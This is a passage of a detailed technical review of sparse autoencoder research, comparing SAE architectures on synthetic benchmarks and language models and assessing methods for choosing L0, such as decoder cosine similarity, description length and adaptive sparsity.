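| L1 penalty | 0.750, 0.765 | 0.583, 0.604 | 0.578, 0.556 |

At an L0 of 25, the SAE type that reconstructs best has the worst F1, and the type with the best F1 and MCC ranks fourth in reconstruction. Across the five types, the rank correlation between variance explained and MCC is zero. SAEs with an L1 penalty have both the worst reconstruction and the lowest MCC, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean lower quality. The ranking varies little between seeds, since the standard deviation of F1 across seeds is below 0.005.

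Supervised classifiers show how much better an SAE could do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe on the activation vectors for each of the 4,096 most common features. These probes reached an average precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974, whereas the best SAE at any L0 reached an F1 of about 0.88.

### Matryoshka SAEs

In the benchmark, the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE contain the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and each group must reconstruct the input alone. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

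$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

An ordinary SAE minimises only the last of these four errors. Matryoshka training allows a higher final error when this sufficiently improves the reconstructions from the smaller groups, so a Matryoshka SAE does worse on the usual plot by design, but it absorbs less. The many trees in the benchmark create many opportunities for absorption, which probably explains why Matryoshka SAEs score best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that Matryoshka SAEs also combine good latents with poor reconstruction on language models.

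Their advantage shrinks at low L0, where their MCC is lower than BatchTopK's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to latents that almost never fire. They reduced the problem by training each group's inactive latents on the error that group left, instead of the much smaller error of the whole SAE.

### Matching Pursuit SAEs

A Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects its latents one at a time, has no separate encoder. It begins with the whole input as its residual $r$, the part still to be explained, and finds the decoder column $d$ that points most strongly along it. It then removes that column's contribution,

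$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (d \cdot r)\,d$$

and repeats this $k$ times. If it selects the same latent twice, it adds the two activations.

This procedure suits reconstruction because every step targets the remaining error, but that error may not come from the feature that a latent is supposed to represent. If the input contains a rare feature with no latent of its own, one of the 4,096 columns will overlap with it by chance, and activating that column's latent will remove a little of the error. I estimate that the best chance overlap removes about 1% of the feature's squared strength in 1,536 dimensions and about 5% in 256 dimensions, where directions overlap more.

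Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of overlap by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 at an L0 of 25. As the features overlapped more, the other four SAE types explained less variance, as expected for a harder problem. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. Many of their latents also duplicated each other. At an L0 of 25, their 4,096 latents had only about 3,400 different true features as their closest matches.

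*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports a similar result. Claude Opus 4.6 tested changes to SAEs on the benchmark, largely by itself. One successful change was an encoder that makes a first guess and then corrects it once, using what the reconstruction missed. Together with other changes, this raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, although the author suspects that some of the gain is specific to this benchmark. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance, but its latents no longer tracked the true features well.

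### Where quality peaks in a narrow SAE

The true L0 isn't obvious when an SAE has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. On average, 34 features are active, but only about 25 of them are among the 4,096 most common. An SAE that learned exactly those 4,096 features would have an L0 of about 25.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tried this adjustment on their 50-feature data, using SAEs with only 25 latents. They took the true L0 to be 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the cleanest latents, while those with a much lower or higher L0 had latents that mixed features more. Even the cleanest latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own, because of hedging.

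On the larger benchmark, the best L0 depends on the score used. Matryoshka SAEs come close to their highest F1 at an L0 of 25. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explain slightly more variance at 25 than at 20, but their F1 is clearly better at 20. Choosing between these two values by reconstruction error would give a BatchTopK SAE an F1 of 0.732 instead of 0.818.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better scores at an L0 of 20 to absorption, which lets an SAE represent its input with fewer active latents. The SAE may then need fewer than 25 active latents to cover most of what it can represent, so many of the remaining firings at an L0 of 25 would be false. This would also explain why Matryoshka SAEs, which absorb less, do better at 25.

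As L0 rises, recall improves and precision falls. To some extent this is just arithmetic. Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for each of the 4,096 most common features, so that 25 firings per input are correct. If we pool all firings, the highest possible scores are:

| L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
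| 35 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 45 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The benchmark averages over latents rather than pooling firings, so its values will differ. But F1 must fall when L0 is far from the number of features the SAE can represent, even if every direction in the dictionary is correct. A peak in F1 is therefore weak evidence that a wrong L0 damages the directions.

MCC doesn't have this problem and shows no such peak. It rose in all five types when L0 increased from 20 to 25. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) trained the same five types at seven L0 values from 15 to 45 and found that MCC stays high at high L0, while F1 declines past a clear optimum in most types. So on the largest synthetic test, an L0 well above 25 does little visible harm to the directions. The extra firings may help approximate features that have no latent, which an SAE of the right width wouldn't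 need to do. An L0 of 45 is only about a third above 34, so these runs don't show what happens at much higher values.

Reconstruction error can mislead when the SAE is too narrow, even if every latent fires correctly. The post on Claude's experiments describes a decoder with 4,096 columns trained on the true feature activations, as if the SAE had a perfect encoder. Its MCC was only about 0.87. The correct directions were available to this decoder, so hedging presumably moved it away from them.

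### A conflicting result

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a different ranking on the same benchmark. TopK SAEs both reconstructed the data best and recovered the most features, while Matryoshka SAEs came last on both. At $k = 20$, the four types had exactly the same order by variance explained as by feature recovery:

| SAE type | Variance explained | Feature recovery |
|---|---|---|
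| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

At $k = 100$, only JumpReLU and BatchTopK swapped ranks, and they were very close on both measures. Selecting by reconstruction error would have found the best SAE in both cases.

The two sets of results are hard to compare because their training settings and recovery scores differ. BatchTopK recovered half as much as TopK at $k = 20$, a surprisingly large gap for two designs that differ only in how they select latents. Training problems may explain part of the gap. Still, the result shows that reconstruction error sometimes ranks SAEs correctly.

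The same paper gives a clearer reason not to treat low error as proof of correct features. On its synthetic data, three of the four types explained around 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### What reconstruction error is still useful for

Some uses of an SAE depend more on an accurate copy of the activation vector than on a correct list of features. For example, if a researcher replaces a model's activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, the later layers lose whatever the SAE missed. If the SAE can activate only five latents, the merged dictionary, with an error of 2.73, is probably a better substitute than the correct one, with an error of 4.88. However, its lower error does not show that its latents are closer to the model's features.

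The counterexample applies only below the true L0, but that doesn't make the plot reliable. When L0 is high enough for every active feature, the correct dictionary no longer has to leave anything out, so a merged one can't have lower error for that reason. But nobody knows how high that is for a language model. Noise and missing latents can also give a wrong dictionary the lower error at or above the true L0, as the theorem of Chidambaram and colleagues and the narrow decoder show. Even without these problems, many wrong dictionaries would have the same error as the correct one.

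Reconstruction error is also precise, but that doesn't make it a good test of features, because a metric can measure the wrong thing and still give stable results. Mean squared error separated four very different SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma-2-2b more clearly and steadily than any of the quality metrics in SAEBench. In a second comparison, between close variants of a Matryoshka SAE, only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

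Chanin therefore used *SynthSAEBench* to check which metrics agree with the true features. Sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier that uses only a few latents can detect a known concept, did reasonably well. With four latents, the classifier's accuracy at detecting a single common feature had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MCC across the SAEs, but only 0.46 with F1. The classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so it doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often. With 16 latents, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

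## Methods for choosing L0

The true features of a language model are unknown, and a wrong dictionary can have lower reconstruction error than the correct one. A method for choosing L0 therefore needs another way to detect wrong latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose the L0 at which the decoder columns overlap least. Other methods add a second training loss, minimize the description length of the activations, or let the number of active latents depend on the input.

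### Overlap between decoder columns

If two latents both contain part of a third feature, their decoder columns overlap even when the features themselves are orthogonal. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity, or $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder columns. For an SAE with $h$ latents and columns $d_1, \dots, d_h$,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

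In the five-feature data, suppose the latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $f_0$, and the fifth latent is exactly $f_0$. Four of the ten pairs of latents then have a cosine of 0.3 and the other six have $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0.174, compared with 0 for the correct dictionary. If the four latents contain a negative amount of $f_0$ instead, four of the cosines become −0.3 and the other six stay at 0.09. Because $c_{\text{dec}}$ averages the absolute values, it is still 0.174.

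Theorem G.1 compares two dictionaries, given orthogonal features $f_1, \dots, f_h$ and $g$. The correct dictionary has columns $f_1, \dots, f_h$. The other mixes $g into them, so its column $i$ is $\sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,f_i + \gamma_i g$. The cosine between columns $i$ and $j$ of the mixed dictionary is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero for the correct dictionary and positive for the mixed one if at least two latents contain $g$.

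Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data with five random seeds at a range of L0 values, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that the true directions had to overlap, the minimum was still at roughly 11. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum was at 7.6, the true L0 of the 25 most common features. The latents of those SAEs still contained parts of the missing features, so some merging can remain even at the L0 where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest and merging is least.

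In a language model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ reflects chance overlap between latents as well as merging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the overlap from merging to dominate, but this depends on how many latents share a feature. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. Suppose 1,000 of 32,000 latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with one shared feature. Pairs of these latents make up only about 0.1% of all pairs, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises by less than half a percent. If all 32,000 latents have a cosine of 0.1 with that feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises by about 11%. The metric is therefore suited to detecting weak merging across the whole dictionary, which is what too low an L0 caused in the synthetic data, but it could easily miss severe merging in a small part of the dictionary.

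### Wrong directions with a perfect score

Theorem G.1 shows that one kind of merging raises $c_{\text{dec}}$, but a dictionary with a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ can still be wrong. The following counterexample is not from *Sparse but Wrong*. Suppose $f_1$ appears alone on 40% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on another 40%, while $f_2$ never appears alone. The columns $u = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ from the example of splitting across latents are orthogonal, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, but neither column matches a feature.

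| | Correct dictionary | $u$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on $f_1$ alone | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Activations on both features | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 |
| L0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| $c_{\text{dec}}$ | 0 | 0 |

An SAE with no biases and the same directions in its encoder and decoder can produce either set of activations. The two dictionaries have the same L0, error and $c_{\text{dec}}$, but if the features appear together more often than $f_1$ appears alone, the wrong dictionary has the lower L0.

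A more familiar case is a dictionary made of a layer's own neurons. Their directions are the coordinate axes, which are orthogonal, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero no matter how polysemantic the neurons are.

The metric $c_{\text{dec}}$ can also penalise a correct dictionary. Theorem G.1 assumes orthogonal features, but a language model may represent related concepts, such as Monday and Tuesday, in similar directions. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the correct pair of latents adds 0.5 to the sum over pairs. The metric would favour an incorrect pair that points along the sum and difference of these directions, which adds nothing because the sum and difference of two vectors of equal length are always orthogonal.

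These examples are a smaller problem when the metric is used only to compare SAEs of the same width that differ in L0. Overlap between true features then raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ at every L0, and moves the minimum only if SAEs with different L0 values learn different sets of similar features. That could well happen in a language model, where nobody knows which overlaps reflect the true features.

### Reliable on one side

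Even on synthetic data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ shows more clearly when L0 is too low than when it is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the curve is nearly flat from the correct L0 up to somewhat higher values. They consider the metric more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the exact optimum.

The two failures described earlier explain this difference. Below the true L0, nearly every latent takes up parts of other features, so overlaps grow across the whole dictionary. Just above it, many latents are still correct, and the errors mostly affect latents for rare features. In the example of too high an L0, the two columns that each turned 20 degrees outwards have an absolute cosine of 0.64, but a few such pairs hardly change an average over all pairs. A researcher can therefore use the curve to reject the steep part on the left with some confidence, but has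 to choose within the flat part by another criterion.

### The metric in the first version

The first version of *Sparse but Wrong*, from August 2025, used a different score, based on how strongly decoder columns project onto the training data. For a batch of $b$ inputs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso subtracted the decoder bias from each input and took its dot product with each of the $h$ decoder columns. They sorted all $b \times h$ results from highest to lowest and read off the value at position $n \times b$:

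$$s_n^{\text{dec}} = z_{\downarrow}[n \cdot b]$$

If the dictionary is correct, an input projects strongly only onto the latents for features it contains. In the 50-feature data, that is 11 latents on average, so the score should be close to zero when $n$ is sufficiently above 11. If latents are merged, an input also projects onto those that contain only one of its features alongside others it lacks, which raises the score. For both values of $n$ that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11 and flat just above it.

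The score requires choosing $n$, which has to be well above any plausible L0. Values up to about half the number of latents worked, but the slope of the curve changed with $n$. The later metric has no such parameter and needs only the decoder weights, which is probably why it replaced the score. Using data would not have resolved the counterexample above, because $u$ and $v$ produce exactly as many large projections as the correct columns.

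### Searching for L0 during training

To plot either score against L0, a researcher has to train a separate SAE for every value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to find the minimum within a single training run. Their search starts with an L0 that is too high, because an SAE that starts too low keeps many wrong latents even after L0 reaches the correct value. It then repeats these steps:

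1. Change L0 by a small amount $\delta$ and train for 100 steps.
2. Measure $c_{\text{dec}}$ as an average over the last 10 steps, to reduce noise.
3. Divide the change in $c_{\text{dec}}$ since the previous measurement by $\delta$, which gives an estimate of the slope.
4. Shift the estimate by 10% of its own size, so that L0 tends to drift downwards where the curve is flat.
5. Pass the result to Adam, a standard optimiser, which changes L0 in the direction that should lower $c_{\text{dec}}$.

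The fourth step matters in the flat region above the true L0, where the estimates are mostly noise and are positive about as often as negative. If two estimates are +1 and −1, the shift turns them into +1.1 and −0.9. Their average is then slightly positive, so the optimiser slowly lowers L0 until it reaches the steep part of the curve. The shift is too small to reverse the sign of an estimate, so a clear slope still determines the direction of the change in L0. The formula in the paper subtracts the 10% instead of adding it, which would push L0 upwards with an ordinary optimiser, so the sign is probably a mistake.

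The search worked very well on synthetic data, but on language models it needed so much tuning that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider its usefulness limited. The starting L0, the size of the shift, the optimiser's learning rate and the smallest and largest permitted changes to L0 all had a big effect. The slope near the minimum is shallow, so L0 easily overshoots it. $c_{\text{dec}}$ also takes many steps to respond to a new L0, so by the time it rises, L0 may already be low enough to cause lasting damage. The slope estimate also includes any change in $c_{\text{dec}}$ that training would have caused without a change in L0.

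The first version describes the same search in nearly the same words and with the same settings, but for the projection score. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the tuning experience concerns $c_{\text{dec}}$ itself.

JumpReLU SAEs reduce the need to search for L0, because on the 50-feature data their L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties.

### Combining a low and a high L0

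Another approach is to train one SAE with two limits at once. The SAE reconstructs each batch twice, first with a low limit $k_1$ on the average number of active latents and then with a higher limit $k_2$. The loss is a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{k_1} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{k_2}$$

This loss resembles the Matryoshka loss but varies L0 instead of width. The 20-feature experiment described earlier, where the true L0 is 5, used $k_1 = 4$ and $k_2 = 8$. The SAE recovered every feature with $\lambda = 20$ but not with $\lambda = 1$.

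A rough calculation shows why the higher limit needs so much weight. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount of $f_0$ in another latent. At the low limit, a small positive $\varepsilon$ supplies some of the missing $f_0$, which reduces the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but it also adds $f_0$ where it doesn't belong, which increases the error in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. At the high limit no $f_0$ is missing, so $\varepsilon$ only increases the error. If this increase is the same at both limits, the best $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/(1+\lambda)$, so at $\lambda = 20$ it is about a tenth of its value at $\lambda = 1$. Some merging should remain, but too little to notice in a plot.

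The calculation applies only to positive merging. If a latent contains a negative amount of $f_0$, the high limit lets the latent for $f_0$ fire slightly to cancel it, so the second loss barely penalizes the error. The low limit encourages this error when features are negatively correlated. The experiment didn't test that case, since all 19 other features were positively correlated with $f_0$. The method may therefore work less well on language models, where many concepts rarely appear together.

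The researcher also has to choose three numbers instead of one. In the experiment, the true L0 was known, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ lay on either side of it. With a language model, the true L0 isn't known, so the researcher would have to guess a range that contains it.

### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose in *Interpretability as Compression* to choose the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits. They imagine sending an activation vector to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to transmit which latents are active and how strongly. With $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each activation, this takes at most about

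$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A public SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per activation, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision.

Sparsity alone would favour an extreme solution, with a separate latent for every possible text and an L0 of 1. Description length penalises this, because identifying one latent in an enormous dictionary takes many bits. For texts of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues report a description length of 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied two terms that should be added. The extreme solution still needs more bits than the SAE, but the difference is far smaller than they report, and the SAE's reconstruction is only approximate.

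Description length can rule out some of the combination latents that L0 favours. If the sender encodes each latent's on-off state separately, a latent that fires with probability $p$ costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. The table applies this to two examples from earlier, ignoring the strengths of the activations. In the first, each feature appears alone on 40% of inputs and both appear on 10%. In the second, a general feature fires on 25% of inputs and a specific one on a fifth of those.

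| Data | Dictionary | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features that sometimes coincide | Correct | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| | With a combination latent | 0.9 | 2.41 |
| General and specific feature | Correct | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| | Full absorption | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| | Correct, with a conditional code | 0.30 | 0.99 |

In the first example, the correct dictionary gives a shorter description despite its higher L0. But the combination latent saves bits if the features occur together often enough, such as when both appear on 40% of inputs and each appears alone on 10%. In the second example, the simple code favours absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a hierarchical code avoids this by sending the state of the specific latent only when the general one is active. This requires an SAE with its latents organised into a hierarchy, which an ordinary SAE lacks.

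Ayonrinde and colleagues select an SAE by first fixing the reconstruction error they will accept. They train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that reach this error, round the activations as coarsely as the error limit allows, and pick the SAE with the shortest description. They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits, while narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had a width and L0 between these and learned strokes that several digits share. The strokes are plausible parts of a digit, but MNIST has no list of true features to check them against.

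The selected L0 depends on how much error the user chooses to accept. At a fixed width and precision, the number of bits grows with L0, so the method selects the lowest L0 that reaches the required error. On the 50-feature data, the merged SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73. If we accept an error of 3, the method selects this SAE over the correct one with an L0 of 11, because it needs about 53 bits instead of 117 at 5 bits per activation. Selecting the correct SAE would require a much stricter error limit. The method also requires a set of trained SAEs, which Ayonrinde and colleagues name as its main limitation.

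### Matching the length of the input

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of active latents from the length of the input vector. If the decoder columns are orthogonal and have length one, the vector of latent activations $a$ has the same length as the input it reconstructs. An SAE can therefore activate latents from the strongest down until the two lengths match. In the earlier "Canada" example, the features have strengths 3, 2, 1 and 1, so the squared length of the input is $9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 15$. The squared length of $a$ rises to 9, 13, 14 and then 15 as latents are added, so the SAE stops after four.

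Lee and colleagues call the target length the "approximate feature activation" (AFA). Their SAE, top-AFA, chooses the number of active latents separately for each input. A second loss term, $(\|a\|_2 - \|x\|_2)^2$, penalises any remaining difference in length.

The rule would detect some of the errors that too high an L0 allows. In the earlier tilted dictionary, the input $f_1$ has length 1, but its activations, 1.23 and 0.45, form a vector of length 1.31. But like $c_{\text{dec}}$, the rule can't detect the wrong columns $u$ and $v$, because any orthonormal dictionary preserves lengths.

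When columns overlap, the lengths match only approximately. For $h$ latents whose largest absolute cosine is $\varepsilon$, Lee and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{1+\varepsilon(h-1)} \le \|a\|_2^2 \le \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{1-\varepsilon(h-1)}$$

The upper limit holds only if $\varepsilon(h-1)$ is below 1. The paper's GPT-2 SAEs have 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, and any dictionary of that size contains a pair of columns with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. This makes $\varepsilon(h-1)$ at least about 430, so the theorem gives no upper limit, and its lower limit is less than a four-hundredth of $\|x\|_2^2$. The approximation may still be good in practice, because few latents are active at once and their overlaps partly cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

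The length of a GPT-2 activation vector may also be a poor indicator of how many features are active. If one very strong direction dominates the vector, it could account for almost all of the target length, and the SAE might stop before activating latents for weaker features.

Lee and colleagues tested top-AFA on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2. On layers 6 and 8 it had a lower reconstruction error than the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs they compared it with. This is weak evidence that it found the right L0, since merged latents can also lower the error. The method also replaces the choice of $k$ with the choice of a weight for the second loss term. Top-AFA improved on the other SAEs only with that term, and for reasons Lee and colleagues don't know, a weight other than 1/32 made it worse than ordinary TopK.

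### A separate number for each input

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) also let the number of active latents vary in *SoftSAE*, but they train a small network to predict it. The network takes the activation vector $x$ and outputs

$$\hat{k}(x) = k_{\max} \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\text{MLP}(x))$$

where the sigmoid function keeps the result between 0 and $k_{\max}$. BatchTopK also activates more latents on some inputs than on others. Stępień and colleagues argue that this variation is largely incidental, since several high activations can reflect redundancy rather than several concepts.

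Selecting exactly $\hat{k}$ latents would give the small network no gradient. For most of training, SoftSAE therefore multiplies each activation by a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to $\hat{k}$. This lets the SAE pass information through latents with tiny weights. In the last phase, Stępień and colleagues freeze the small network and switch to ordinary selection of the top latents.

When trained on image representations from CLIP, a model that links images and text, SoftSAE predicted a low number of active features, $\hat{k}$, for images with one object on a plain background and a high number for images with several objects or with text. Covering parts of complex images with black rectangles lowered $\hat{k}$ less than blurring or other gradual changes did. Sharp edges seem to raise $\hat{k}$ even when they add no concept, so it isn't simply a count of the concepts in an image.

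SoftSAE requires the user to choose the average L0 by setting a budget $k$, rather than finding it automatically. The loss includes a penalty that grows once the average of $\hat{k}$ exceeds the budget. Below the budget, the penalty is small and more active latents still reduce the reconstruction error, so the average L0 ends up slightly below $k$. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, budgets of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 gave L0 values of 18.0, 36.7, 74.4, 152.7 and 302.4.

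The budget strongly affected the latents. The table gives the Gemma SAEs' absorption scores from SAEBench (lower is better).

| Budget $k$ | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.299 |
| 40 | 0.267 | 0.056 | 0.226 |
| 80 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| 160 | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| 320 | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.029 |

SoftSAE had somewhat less feature absorption than BatchTopK at every L0 budget, but took about six hours to train instead of two and a half. Raising the budget from 20 to 160 reduced absorption far more than switching from BatchTopK to SoftSAE did. The average L0, which the user still has to choose, therefore matters more for absorption than how the SAE distributes it among inputs.

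## What L0 does in language-model autoencoders

Because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers train SAEs at many L0 values and track measures that should improve when the latents are right. SAEs score poorly on most of these measures at very low L0. The best L0 differs between measures, and some measures keep improving well above the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for the models they tested.

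### The sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and used three random seeds at every L0. For each SAE, they measured sparse probing performance and $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average overlap between decoder columns.

The probing tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which collected 113 sets of labelled texts. In one task, a classifier has to tell whether a headline appeared on a front page, and in another, whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". The method finds the few latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used more than 100 of these tasks and reported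 the F1 score.

On both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked at about the same L0. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, like the curves from synthetic data. The Gemma curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore read the best L0 from the bend in the curve, although they had used the minimum for synthetic data. People can disagree about where a curve bends, so 200 is a rough figure.

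The layer 12 experiments on Gemma-2-2b used twice as much training text, a billion tokens, and covered both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, and probing performance again peaked near the bend in the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve. Above the bend, $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing performance agreed less well. A further BatchTopK sweep covered layer 20.

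On layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ ranged from roughly 0.02 to 0.04. Random columns in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would give about 0.017, so near the best L0 the columns overlap only slightly more than random ones. A value of 0.035 would require a change across the whole dictionary. For example, every column could have a cosine of about 0.18 with one shared direction, or the columns could be random but confined to about 520 dimensions. An SAE with very few active latents has to use them on the directions in which the activations vary most, which could crowd its columns together even if each one matched a feature. The rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ is consistent with merging, but merging may not be its only cause.

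The probing peak has a similar weakness. Kantamneni and colleagues run their probes on the last token of each text. At an L0 of 20, only about 20 of the 32,768 latents are active on that token, so a latent for the probed concept may not fire even if its direction is perfect. A higher L0 lets it fire, which improves the probe without any change in the dictionary. One could separate the two effects by letting an SAE trained at an L0 of 20 activate 200 latents during probing. If it matched an SAE trained at 200, its directions would not be the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report this test.

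On layer 12, F1 also varied little across the sweep, staying between roughly 0.78 and 0.84 with 16 latents per probe. Probes of this size barely distinguished good SAEs from bad ones on SynthSAEBench. They can combine several imperfect latents, so they are a weak test of whether any single latent is right.

The sweeps are good evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for these SAEs, because both measures are clearly worse there. The evidence for 200 is weaker, and it comes from only three of Gemma's 26 layers, one of Llama's 16, and a single width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that sweeping every layer would take too much compute, but they see no reason to expect different behaviour in the other layers. Their experiments with narrow SAEs suggest that the best L0 would change with width.

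### JumpReLU at high L0

On layer 12, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs gave similar results at low L0. At high L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less for JumpReLU SAEs than for BatchTopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAEs were much better at sparse probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU SAEs have a threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK SAEs have only one.

A made-up example shows why this could matter. Suppose latent A scores 10 when its feature is present and 3 on some inputs where other features merely overlap with it. Latent B represents a weaker feature, and scores 2 when that feature is present and 0.5 on false alarms.

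| Thresholds | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for both | Correct | Never fires |
| 2.5 for both | Also fires on false alarms | Never fires |
| 1 for both | Also fires on false alarms | Correct |
| 4 for A, 1 for B | Correct | Correct |

Raising the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE lowers the threshold that all latents share, but no shared threshold suits both latent A and latent B. At a threshold of 2.5, A fires too often and B fires too rarely.

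A BatchTopK SAE can partly compensate through its encoder biases, which shift each latent's score. With a bias of −1.5 for A, a bias of 0.5 for B and a shared threshold of 2, both latents fire at the right times, but their activations are 8.5 and 2.5 instead of 10 and 2, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. Consistent with this, encoder biases varied much more between latents in the trained BatchTopK SAEs than in the JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a related explanation: the BatchTopK threshold gets no gradient during training, so the SAE can't adjust it together with its other weights.

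The BatchTopK threshold fell as L0 rose, because more latents had to fire. The average JumpReLU threshold was much lower and, surprisingly, rose with L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this rise may only have offset a rise in the encoder biases. The JumpReLU thresholds also varied more at high L0, which they take as evidence that each latent learns its own threshold.

This evidence is indirect because the JumpReLU loss also penalises active latents, and that penalty alone discourages splitting across latents. Testing a BatchTopK SAE with the same penalty, or a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold, would show which difference matters.

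JumpReLU training also doesn't seem to reach the right L0 by itself on a language model, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report no plateau for Gemma like the one seen on synthetic data.

### Too high for some latents, too low for others

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for merging by projecting Gemma's layer 12 activations onto the decoder columns of four BatchTopK SAEs and plotting a histogram of the projections. As with the projection score in the first version of their paper, a correct dictionary should give mostly values close to zero. When latents are merged, most activations have some positive or negative projection onto them, which widens the peak around zero.

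| L0 | Share of latents active | Peak around zero | Large positive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | Wide | |
| 200 | 0.6% | Much narrower | |
| 750 | 2.3% | Narrower still | A large hump, starting at about 10 |
| 2,000 | 6.1% | Wide | |

The results for 10, 200 and 2,000 are consistent with a best L0 near 200. The result for 750 is harder to explain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at 750 some latents had become cleaner than at 200 while others had started to mix features. An L0 of 750 would then be too low for the first group and too high for the second, as a shared threshold of 2.5 is in the example above.

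The hump could have other causes. At an L0 of 750, nearly four times as many latents are active as at 200, so we would expect more large positive projections even from a correct dictionary. Several latents that all point partly along one very strong direction, like those Delisle and Tan found, would also produce a hump. Because the histogram combines all latents, it can't show whether the hump comes from a small group of bad latents or from many good ones. A separate histogram for each latent would help distinguish these cases.

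### Probing and concept editing in other studies

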